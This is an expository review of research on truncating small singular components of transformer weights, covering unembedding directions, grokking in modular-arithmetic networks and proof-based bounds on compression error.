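### Weak directions of the vocabulary matrix

Weak components matter in the unembedding too. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Cancedda that deleting the unembedding's weakest directions from the residual stream in the middle of a model raises the loss by disturbing attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives most of a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to copy. The attention has to go somewhere because a head's attention weights must add up to one.

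The unembedding hardly amplifies these directions, so a signal along them has little direct effect on the logits. The model can use them to pass information between layers without changing its output much. Later heads can still respond strongly to the signal, because a direction that is weak in the unembedding may be strong in their QK matrices. Truncating only the unembedding leaves the signal in the residual stream, while deleting the directions from the stream removes it for every later layer.

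Cancedda also found that deleting the weakest directions after the final layers raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. No attention head comes after that point, so attention sinks can't explain this increase. Xu looked for the reason in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. He divided the unembedding's singular directions into twenty bands of equal size and, in the residual stream after the last block, replaced the component in one band with its average over 512 other documents. This is equivalent to removing that band from the unembedding and adding back the average of what was removed.

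The mean square of the singular values in the weakest band is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, so deleting the band leaves about 98% of the squared weight. Yet deleting it raised the cross-entropy on web text by 0.17 to 1.23, which multiplies the perplexity by 1.2 to 3.4. The KL divergence was 3.3 to 21 times as large as when Xu deleted the same number of random directions.

Part of this is because the state in most of the models was larger along the weakest directions than along random ones. Xu therefore also rescaled the random changes to the same length as those along the weakest directions. Changes along the weakest directions then moved the logits less than the random changes did, but still changed the model's predictions several times as much. They replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

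One change can move the logits less than another and still alter the prediction more, because the effect depends on how probable the affected words are. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of about one half each after "She poured the milk into the". If a change raises the logit of "cup" by a small amount ε and lowers that of "glass" by ε, the squared distance between the old and new logits is 2ε², and the KL divergence is about ε²/2. If the same change is made to the logits of two very improbable words, the squared distance is still 2ε², but the KL divergence is almost zero.

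When the logits change only slightly, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of those changes, with each token weighted by its probability. The singular values weight all tokens equally, though nearly all of them are improbable in any given context. A direction along which the vocabulary varies little therefore has a small singular value, but it can still separate the few tokens that are probable in a given context.

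Xu checked this by taking the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most probable tokens and measuring how much of its squared length lies in the weakest band. A random direction would have 5% of its squared length there, and the difference between two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary has less. For two tokens drawn in proportion to their frequency, the share is 7 to 11 times as large as for the random pair, and the model's two leading candidates have 1.3 to 1.6 times as much again. So most of the effect comes from a general property of common tokens, and a smaller part comes from the specific context.

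Deleting the strongest band of singular directions did at least as much damage as deleting the weakest in nine of the ten models, with Llama-3.1-8B as the exception. For a given movement of the logits, the KL divergence stayed within about a factor of two of that for random changes in most bands, and rose steeply only in the weakest few. The order of the singular values is therefore most misleading among the smallest ones, which truncation removes first.

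### How the results fit together

These experiments differ in what they removed. Sharma and colleagues truncated one matrix, usually in a late MLP layer, after searching for the one where truncation worked best. Staats and colleagues deleted components from every matrix of a type, so no intact matrix of that type could make up for the loss. Cancedda and Xu studied the directions of the unembedding matrix, which LASER, the method of Sharma and colleagues, does not change.

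The experiments also used different measures of success. LASER's gains are in accuracy on particular questions, while the other studies measured how well models predict ordinary text. LASER made GPT-J worse at this too, raising its perplexity. Deleting weak components can remove a model's preference for common words. That preference is unhelpful for answering quiz questions but useful for predicting almost all other text.

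Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement with LASER to fine-tuning. They argue that weak components matter mainly after fine-tuning, and Sharma and colleagues tested models without any additional fine-tuning. But the Pythia model that Staats and colleagues tested had not been fine-tuned either, and deleting the weakest tenth of its MLP components still did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. Fine-tuning may make the weak components more important, but it can't fully explain the disagreement.

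The choice of matrix to decompose also matters. *Shortcuts in the Tail* takes the SVD of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, rather than of the weights themselves. In three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, truncating this change reduced reliance on misleading shortcuts, measured as a gap between groups of examples. The gap shrank by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, a set of online comments, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points on all four benchmarks.

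This is consistent with the BERT result because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so even the strongest component of the change may lie along directions that are weak in the full matrix. Truncating the full matrix would then delete what the model learned during fine-tuning, even though truncating only the change would preserve most of it.

### Weighting the error by the inputs

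Data-aware truncation takes into account the inputs to a layer, which plain truncation ignores. It looks for the rank-k matrix Ŵ that minimises the average of ‖Wx − Ŵx‖², where x runs over the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes a sample of text, called the calibration data.

Let C be the average of xxᵀ over those inputs. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each input, and its other entries show which inputs occur together. Any such matrix can be written as C = SSᵀ, for example with S lower triangular. The average error is then the sum of the squared entries of (W − Ŵ)S. This is the quantity that Eckart and Young minimised, with WS in place of W. So the best choice is

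Ŵ = (WS)ₖ S⁻¹

where (WS)ₖ is the truncated SVD of WS. The error equals the sum of the squares of the singular values of WS that the truncation drops. If C has no inverse, some combinations of inputs never occur in the calibration data, and the method needs a small correction, such as adding a little to the diagonal.

Suppose W has 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the two inputs are unrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 9. Plain truncation to rank one keeps the 3 and deletes the 2, which loses 2² × 9 = 36 of the total mean square output of 45, or 80%. Here S has 1 and 3 on its diagonal, so WS has 3 and 6. Data-aware truncation therefore keeps the second component and loses only 9 of 45, or 20%. (For the matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal in the first section, WS has two equal singular values, so neither component is the better one to delete.)

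The method also takes advantage of inputs that rise and fall together. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which copies two inputs unchanged, and each input has a mean square of 1 and their product has a mean of 0.9. The singular values of W are equal, so in plain truncation the choice of which component to keep is arbitrary, and keeping just one input would lose half of the output's mean square. Data-aware truncation keeps the direction in which both inputs are equal, which accounts for 95% of the mean square.

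Xu compared this kind of truncation with plain SVD on the unembedding, adapting a compression method called SVD-LLM. He removed 5, 10 or 20% of the rank without retraining. At every level and in every model, plain SVD truncation increased the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions, although in almost every case it changed the logits less.

Xu also ranked the singular directions by how much deleting each one should change the predictions, using the probability-weighted variance described above. Deleting the lowest-ranked directions increased the loss less than random deletion in all ten models at 10 and 20% of the rank, and in most of them at 5%. The data-aware version did even better in most models, although it minimises only the error in the logits. It has an advantage because it can use any set of directions, not just singular ones. At 20% of the rank, it kept part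 of the four weakest bands, which plain truncation deletes entirely.

The results on tasks are less clear. Xu mentions two other studies that deleted the weakest directions at the final layer and found little change in the ranking of the top tokens or in task accuracy. He repeated one of these deletions, from the HARP method, on Llama-3.1-8B with his own web text. The deletion changed the most probable token more often than random changes of equal length did. HARP used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the discrepancy.

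These comparisons cover one matrix, with no later layers to amplify an error, no retraining and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Damage that the average conceals

The loss from deleting the unembedding's weakest band was very uneven across documents. For each document, Xu subtracted the effect of random changes of the same length from the effect of the deletion. The median of this excess was between −0.13 and 0.02, so the deletion affected the typical document about as much as random changes did. The 10% of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63 to 115% of the total excess. The share can exceed 100% because the other documents together did slightly better than under random changes.

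If the average excess is 0.5 and a tenth of the documents accounts for all of it, the excess in those documents averages 5. Their probability of the correct token is then on average about 150 times lower than after a random change of the same size. The median would not show this, and the mean alone would suggest moderate damage everywhere.

The damage occurred mostly where the two leading tokens differ along the deleted directions. Across documents in each model, the overlap between the tokens' difference and the deleted directions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.82 with the relative change in the prediction. The damage was also greatest where the original model was most confident, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain what a model knows well. In the Pythia models, the excess loss was 0.23 to 2.02 in the most confident third of documents and 0.01 to 0.33 in the least confident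 third.

Xu did not sort the documents by subject or by the skill they require, so it isn't clear whether the damage is greatest on rare kinds of text. LASER provides a partial answer, but for improvements rather than damage. Its benefits were largest for rarely mentioned facts, while text prediction got slightly worse on average. In both cases, the effect on a subset of inputs was much larger than the average effect or had the opposite sign.

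Data-aware truncation can make this problem worse. For example, suppose two components have the same singular value. The inputs along the first always have a size of 1. The inputs along the second have a size of 10 on one token in a thousand and are otherwise zero, so their mean square is only 0.1. Data-aware truncation deletes the second component first, because this adds a tenth as much squared error on average. But on the rare token, the squared error is 100 times what deleting the first would have caused.

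If the calibration text doesn't contain the rare token, the method measures no error from deleting the component. Perplexity on similar text won't reveal the loss either, since that text also lacks the token. A researcher who cares about a particular skill therefore has to include examples of it in both the calibration data and the tests. Even in a small network that only does modular arithmetic, truncation can remove that skill while keeping most of the weight.

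## Modular arithmetic, where most of the weight is kept and the skill is lost

Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, the remainder after dividing 150 by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on every one. The same procedure answers them all, so an average score is unlikely to hide the loss of a rare skill. Researchers also know which algorithm small transformers learn for this task, but they don't know the algorithms behind most of what language models do.

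A small transformer trained on some of the questions usually memorises those and gets the rest wrong. Thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on the rest rises to nearly 100%, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network, with a single block and 512 MLP neurons, does modular addition after grokking.

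### Addition by rotation

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer c the score

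cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One frequency doesn't separate the candidate answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

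### Ten directions in the output map

Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP output matrix by the unembedding. The product has 113 rows and 512 columns, and each column shows how one neuron affects the scores of the 113 answers. Any such column can be written exactly as a weighted sum of the 113 waves in the Fourier basis, which are a constant plus a cosine and a sine for each of 56 frequencies. If the network uses the algorithm above, only ten of these waves should matter, the cosine and sine of each of the five key frequencies.

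Keeping only those ten components left a remainder whose norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was under 0.55% of the whole matrix's norm. Squaring 0.55% gives about 0.003%, so the ten components hold more than 99.99% of the squared weight.

To test whether the network needs the leftover part, Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activity onto the ten directions. The cross-entropy loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The improvement has no practical importance, since the network was already almost certain of every answer, but it shows that the leftover part isn't needed. When they removed the ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

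They got similar results from four other training runs, which used three or four frequencies each. Removing the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others lowered it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a related test on addition modulo 31, which used randomly chosen frequencies as a control and also found that the networks depend on their leading frequencies.

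Six frequencies are prominent in the embedding matrix, but the later layers make significant use of only five, so the size of the weights alone would not have identified the right components.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training steps, while accuracy on new questions stayed low. Weight decay then removed what the network had memorised, and accuracy jumped. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly found that weight decay prunes the unused frequencies in two-layer networks. If this account is right, weight decay should make a network easier to describe with a few components.

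### Three ways to truncate a model

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, came to almost the opposite conclusion. Xu trained transformers to compute x + y, xy and x² + y², all modulo 97. The three tasks share a trunk of attention and MLP layers, and each has its own output matrix. Xu trained a model for each combination of three sizes (315,427, 580,387 and 2,209,059 parameters) and five strengths of weight decay, and all 15 models grokked.

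Xu compressed the change in each trunk matrix since initialisation, ΔW, rather than the trained matrix itself. ΔW is the trained matrix minus its random starting values. Xu then added the compressed changes back to the starting values and tested the rebuilt model. The embeddings and output matrices kept their trained values.

Per-matrix SVD truncates each ΔW separately, to the same rank in every matrix.

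Joint SVD is meant to find patterns that the matrices share. It flattens each ΔW into one long row, pads the shorter rows with zeros, and stacks the rows into a table. The table has one row per trunk matrix, which is 12 rows for the smallest model and 24 for the other two, so an SVD with that many components reproduces it exactly.

For trajectory PCA, Xu saved the model at many points during training, wrote each copy as one long list of parameters, subtracted the starting values, and took the SVD of the resulting table. Each component is a direction in which all the parameters move together. The rebuilt model keeps only the part of the final change that lies along the first few components.

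The table gives the average accuracy on the three tasks, in per cent. Random guessing would score about 1%.

| Model | Weight decay | Per-matrix SVD, rank 64 | Joint SVD, half rank | Trajectory PCA, 3 components | Trajectory PCA, 5 components | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 67.3 | 0.9 | 84.5 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Small | 0.2 | 60.6 | 1.1 | 86.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| Small | 0.3 | 21.6 | 0.9 | 57.4 | 93.5 | 99.1 |
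| Small | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Small | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 84.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 86.9 | 2.0 | 86.3 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 66.0 | 1.3 | 80.6 | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 37.9 | 1.1 | 91.6 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 28.5 | 2.5 | 95.2 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Large | 0.1 | 74.2 | 2.7 | 92.3 | 97.3 | 99.1 |
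| Large | 0.2 | 75.3 | 4.2 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| Large | 0.3 | 70.4 | 2.7 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 98.8 |
| Large | 0.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Large | 1.0 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 98.9 |

Xu also reports that truncating the change in every trunk matrix to rank 50 keeps about 88% of the change's squared weight but reduces accuracy to chance. Xu concludes from these results that the learned algorithm is "holographic", meaning it is spread over all the matrices and can't be found by decomposing them one at a time.

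### Discrepancies in the figures

Truncating each matrix separately to rank 64 causes a severe loss of skill in some models and a moderate loss in others. In the preprint's table, accuracy after truncation ranges from 3.3% to 86.9%, with a median of 37.9%, and only the three models with the strongest weight decay score below 10%. The preprint's introduction gives a figure of about 1%, but the table is the better guide. The 1% may come from *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), a companion paper in which Xu found 0.8–1.1% at rank 64 for models trained on two tasks.

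The 88% is also hard to reconcile with Xu's other figures. On average, capturing 90% of the squared change takes about 65 of the 128 components, and capturing 99% takes about 102. In a single matrix, components 51 to 65 would then be weaker than the ones after them, which is impossible because an SVD orders components by strength. Averaging over different matrices may explain the discrepancy, but the exact share kept when accuracy is at chance is uncertain.

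### Errors in many matrices at once

Xu writes that truncating "even a single weight matrix" destroys performance, but the experiments truncated all the trunk matrices together. Truncating only one might do little damage. In the smallest model, a signal can pass through eight matrices, two in each attention layer and two in each MLP layer. If each truncated matrix preserved 88% of the signal's squared size and replaced the rest with error, 36% would remain after all eight. In a model with four blocks, 13% would remain.

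This is only a rough illustration. The residual stream carries signals past each layer, and errors in the query and key matrices change where the model attends, which can do more or less damage. But a model could fail this test even if most of its matrices can each be truncated alone with little harm. The experiments with small singular values in language models also differed in how many matrices they truncated. Researchers have proved limits on how far truncation errors can build up in a small transformer.

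Joint SVD doesn't provide much additional evidence. The 500th entry of a query matrix has no connection with the 500th entry of an MLP matrix, so the rows of the stacked table are probably almost perpendicular, as unrelated lists of this length usually are. If so, each strong component is mostly the entire change in one matrix during training. Keeping half of the components then resets about half of the matrices to their random starting values, and few models would still work after that.

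### The random start

More seriously, the change in a matrix can have high rank even when the trained matrix has low rank. Suppose a 2×2 matrix starts with 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and training changes the diagonal to 3 and 0. The trained matrix has rank one, but the change has 2 and −1 on its diagonal, so it has rank two. Truncating the change to rank one keeps only the 2, and adding back the initial matrix gives a diagonal of 3 and 1. The rebuilt matrix still has the 1 that training had removed.

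Something like this probably happened in Xu's models, although Xu doesn't discuss it. At each step, weight decay multiplied the weights by 1 minus 0.001 times its strength. The smallest model took about 25,000 steps to grok at strength 1.0 and about 157,000 at strength 0.1. In both cases, decay would leave less than a millionth of the starting values, apart from anything the other updates restored. The change in the weights therefore includes the starting matrix, which is random and has full rank, with its signs reversed.

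Xu's own measurements fit this explanation. Averaged over the trunk matrices, capturing 90% of the squared change takes 44–52% of the components, and capturing 99% takes 77–80%. The changes are spread over nearly as many components as random matrices of the same shapes, which would need about 56% and 82% by the Marchenko–Pastur law.

The explanation would also account for the effect of weight decay. Stronger decay made the models much harder to truncate but hardly changed the distribution of the singular values. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, so any leftover from the random start would be larger in comparison and do more harm. Xu instead infers that stronger decay moves important information into the weak components. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that grokking coincides with low-rank solutions in all the weight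 matrices, in both modular arithmetic and image classification, and that neither grokking nor low-rank solutions occur without enough weight decay. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) describes its results, mostly on modular addition, as consistent with weight decay favouring low rank.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tested this directly in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* by truncating the trained weights themselves. They used a one-layer transformer modelled on Nanda and colleagues' network, for addition modulo 97. In 29 training runs that grokked, 8–13 singular directions per matrix were enough to keep the outputs within 10% of the originals, compared with 27–53 before grokking. They appear to have truncated one matrix at a time, so their result doesn't show how much of Xu's loss came from the random start and how much from truncating all the matrices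 together.

### Few components, each as large as the model

Trajectory PCA restores 93.5–99.4% accuracy with five components, but each component contains a number for every parameter it rebuilds. If the components cover the whole of the smallest model, the five take about 1.6 million numbers, five times as many as the model itself. Only the five coefficients take little space. Xu calls the starting weights plus three to five components a "dramatically compact representation", which is true only for someone who already has the components.

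Any trained model can be rebuilt exactly from one direction of this kind, the total change in its weights over training. Trajectory PCA uses nearly the same information, because its table includes copies of the model from late in training. In Xu's runs, the first component accounts for 90–97% of the trajectory's variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, found that the PCA of real training runs resembles that of a random walk with drift. A trajectory that fits into a few components is therefore weak evidence of an organised solution.

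The low dimension may not be general either. In the earlier *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), Xu found three- or four-dimensional trajectories in transformers with only attention layers, but no clear collapse to so few dimensions in models with MLP layers. The models in the later paper have MLP layers. The two papers used different tasks and counted dimensions differently, which may explain the disagreement.

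The comparison with per-matrix SVD is also uneven, because in the companion paper's two-task models, trajectory PCA succeeded only when its components held 99.2–99.9% of the variance, whereas the rank-50 truncation kept about 88% of the squared weight. This difference can't fully explain the results, though. In the same paper, Xu kept the largest half of the entries in the weight change, which held 99.3% of its squared size, and accuracy was still at chance.

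Multiplying the whole change by 0.95 or 1.05 also reduced accuracy to 0.7–1.5%. This scaling deletes no component, and its squared error is only 0.25% of the squared change. If the result holds up, these models are fragile to many kinds of error, and their failure after truncation is not specific evidence that the weak components carry the algorithm. Adding random errors of the same size would show whether truncation is unusually harmful, but Xu does not report this test. The drop in accuracy from scaling is surprisingly large for networks that rescale their signals before every layer, so it needs independent replication.

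Another of Xu's experiments counts against the claim that the tasks are inseparable in the weights. For each task, Xu found the ten directions in parameter space along which the task's gradients were largest and removed them from the final weights. Removing the addition directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10–35 points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than 1%. Xu describes this as separation in the network's activity, but the directions were removed from the weights. They are specific to a task, though they may not match the singular components of any one matrix.

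### How both results could be true

Xu's results don't conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues about the last step of the computation. Nanda and colleagues' figure of 0.55% is for the map from neurons to answers, and Xu's main tests truncated only the layers before the output matrices. When Xu truncated just the output matrices to rank 64, accuracy stayed above 99%.

The choice of basis can't explain the difference. By the Eckart–Young theorem, a rank-ten SVD approximates Nanda and colleagues' matrix at least as well as their ten waves do. The SVD might return shifted waves or mix frequencies of similar strength, but it would still reveal the low rank.

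The number of tasks may matter, since the three tasks need different waves. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, so a network can multiply by adding exponents, which requires waves over the exponents rather than the numbers. The third task needs waves over the squares. But if each task used five frequencies, with two directions each, the three together would need only 30 directions. This is a guess, since nobody has fully reverse-engineered these networks, but it suggests that three tasks alone would not require 64 components. Xu's models also have two or four blocks instead of one and normalise their signals between layers, and the effect of these differences on rank is unknown.

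The most likely explanation is that Xu truncated the change in the weights instead of the weights themselves, and did so in every trunk matrix at once. This is an inference, and testing it would require truncating the trained weights of Xu's models, first in one matrix and then in all of them.

Even a network trained on a single task may not have low rank. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and no attention on modular addition, using squared-error loss. Keeping 65 of 128 directions preserved its test accuracy, but keeping its outputs within 10% of the original values took 122–127. With cross-entropy loss, matching the outputs that closely took 70–81 directions by the end of training. The squared-error network had much weaker weight decay than the transformer. That decay was only enough to shrink the starting weights to about 37% of their original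 size, so part of the network's high rank may be left over from its random start. Xu measured only accuracy, so the models rebuilt from five trajectory components may also differ more from the originals than their scores suggest.

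## A small transformer whose compression error is bounded by proof

Running a modular-addition network on every possible input gives its exact accuracy. But for other tasks, the number of possible inputs grows so fast with their length that running them all soon becomes impossible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead described a small transformer by a few components, bounded the error of this description, and used the bound to prove a minimum accuracy for the original network.

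### A transformer that finds the largest number

The transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream of 32 numbers. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starts, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy across all possible inputs.

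The model gives its answer at the position of the last number, so only the attention from that position matters. The researchers multiplied the QK matrix by the embedding on both sides to get a 64-by-64 table. The entry in row i and column j is the score the head gives to the number j when the last number is i. The head divides these scores by √32, or about 5.7, and makes each attention weight proportional to e raised to the power of the result.

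This table's first singular value is about 7,800 and its second is about 13, averaged over the 151 models. Since the table's rank is at most 32, the first component accounts for more than 99.99% of the sum of its squared entries.

The component makes the head attend more to larger numbers. Its singular vector for the last number is almost constant, with every entry close to 1/8, so the scores hardly depend on the last number. The entries of the vector for the numbers attended to rise steadily as the number goes from 0 to 63. Each increase of 1 in the number adds about 1.24 to the score after the division, so the head attends about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40.

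The OV matrix copies the number the model attends to. For numbers above about 6, attending to a number raises its logit more than any other number's. Only about one input in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the effect of order on the attention scores, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Proof as a worst-case ablation

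An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained part of a network with zeros or averages and measures what happens. This doesn't limit what the real unexplained part might do on inputs that nobody tried. Gross and colleagues used what they call a pessimal ablation, which assumes that the omitted part does as much harm as its proven limits allow. An input counts as correct only if the model would still answer it correctly under this assumption. (Some methods of learning components search for a harmful ablation instead, which is cheaper but can miss the worst case.)

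Suppose the rank-one component puts the largest number's score 3 ahead of all the others, and the leftover can change the difference between two scores by at most 1. The largest number's score is then still at least 2 ahead. But if the best available proof only bounds that change at 4, it can't guarantee that the largest number stays ahead, even if the true change is 0.1.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by hand, that a program given the weights of any model with this architecture never returns more than that model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one model's weights. The record makes up almost all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They left the rounding errors of computer arithmetic to later work.

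### What each proof guarantees

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. The table gives the average guaranteed accuracy for the main ones and the approximate amount of computation each requires, which the researchers rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million (2²⁵) |
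| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million (2²¹) |
| Low-rank attention | 67.5% | 4 million (2²²) |
| Low-rank attention, error bounded by SVD alone | 28.4% | 4 million (2²²) |
| Low-rank attention, four matrices kept separate | 31.6% | 2 million (2²¹) |

Brute force runs the model on every input and requires no understanding of it. The cubic proof considers only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³. It relies on an attention head's output being a weighted average. To show that the model is right on (12, 40, 30, 5), the proof only needs to check inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as (12, 40, 12, 5) and (30, 40, 30, 5). If one of these checks fails, the proof counts every input that depends on it as wrong, although the model may answer some of them correctly. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the first three numbers.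 These simplifications lower the guaranteed accuracy by 4.6 percentage points but make the proof about four million times shorter.

The sub-cubic proof uses more of the interpretation and considers only two numbers at a time. Because the head attends so much more to larger numbers, the exact value of a much smaller one hardly matters, and a single worst case can cover all its possible values. This doesn't work when another number is too close to the largest, so the program could not verify about 6.9% of inputs for the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely.

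Bounding parts of the computation separately causes further losses. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y ranges from 0 to 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10, because the first assumes y is 0 and the second assumes y is 10. To reduce this problem, Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

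The low-rank proofs calculate the strongest components of the attention table exactly and bound the rest. The best of them guarantees only 2.7 points less than the sub-cubic proof, but it saves no computation when the model handles just 64 numbers. It should do so when the model has to handle many more. Even then, the program would have to multiply out the OV table in full, because the researchers found no way to bound it with less computation.

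A part that hardly affects the model can also make the guarantee nearly useless. The last number slightly affects the output through a direct path that bypasses the attention head. When Gross and colleagues bounded this effect by SVD alone, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 inputs. These are probably inputs in which all four numbers are the same, since the program checks those exactly.

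The benefit of short proofs is clearer with longer inputs. For models that find the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. Sampling inputs is simpler and gave an estimated average accuracy of about 99.5%, but the proof's bound is certain. Because the proof bounds each group of inputs separately, it can also give a guarantee for a different distribution of inputs.

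### Why small errors in four matrices give a useless bound

The attention table is the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the number attended to. Approximating each matrix separately would avoid multiplying them together, but the proof would then have to allow for the worst combination of the four approximation errors.

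Suppose each matrix is off by up to 5% of its norm (its largest singular value). Multiplying out (A₁ + E₁)(A₂ + E₂)(A₃ + E₃)(A₄ + E₄), where the E's are the errors, gives the true product plus fifteen error terms. The four terms with one error can each reach 5% of the product of the A's norms. The six terms with two errors can each reach 0.25%, and the other five are smaller. Together, the fifteen terms can reach 1.05⁴ − 1, or 21.6%, of the product of the norms.

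The total is this large only if all the errors point in the same harmful direction. If the four main errors were perpendicular, they would add up to only √4 × 5% = 10%. The difference grows with the number of matrices. For twenty matrices, the worst case is 165%, while perpendicular errors of 5% each would add up to about 22%.

The product of the norms can also be far larger than the norm of the product. For example, suppose one diagonal matrix has entries 10 and 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 10. Each has a norm of 10, so their norms multiply to 100, but their product is the identity matrix, whose norm is 1. An error of 5% of 100 would be five times as large as the product.

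Gross and colleagues examined this problem in one trained model. They removed the strongest components from the four matrices, and the remainder resembled random noise. Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, so only the difference between two scores in the same row matters. The remainder changed this difference by less than 1.85. On the same scale, moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 6.9.

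| How to bound the leftover | Largest score difference | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate it exactly | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Add up row differences, after multiplying some matrices | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Add up row differences, keeping all four matrices separate | 97 | 14 |
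| Multiply the root sums of squares of the four matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

The last bound is useless because the smallest and largest numbers differ by only 63. Under this bound, the leftover could completely reverse the head's preference for larger numbers, but it actually changes the scores by less than a third of one step.

The row-difference method gives a tighter bound because it uses the differences between entries, which are what matter for the proof. For each row of the last matrix, it multiplies the largest difference between two entries by the absolute value of that row's input, then adds up the results. It still overestimates the error by a factor of about fifty when applied to four separate matrices.

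Multiplying out the matrices shows how much their errors cancel, but the low-rank description was supposed to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a description with few components could be very accurate, but nobody could prove it without doing most of the original computation.

### Tighter bounds for matrices closer to rank one

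The 151 models differ slightly in how close their attention tables are to rank one. Gross and colleagues found that models with a higher ratio of the table's first singular value to its second got tighter guarantees from various low-rank proofs. The trend was clearest when they bounded the leftover by its largest singular value. An increase of 100 in the ratio then added about 2 points to the guarantee, and differences in the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between models.

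They take this as evidence that more faithful descriptions give better guarantees. But the relationship is partly built into this bound, which depends directly on the size of the singular values that the description leaves out.

The fitted line gives a guarantee of about 56% at the average ratio of 620, but the table lists 28.4%, so the two figures must come from different versions of the proof. The version in the table may omit the averaging step described above. If it does, the large drop from 67.5% is not entirely due to bounding the error by SVD.

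Across different kinds of proof, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more of the interpretation give weaker guarantees because they are also shorter. The strength of a guarantee is therefore a fair measure of a description's faithfulness only when the proofs have similar lengths.

### Typical-case guarantees

For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones. They cite a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu to estimate a quantity by presuming its parts are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. In the example with four errors of 5%, such an estimate would be about 10% instead of 21.6%.

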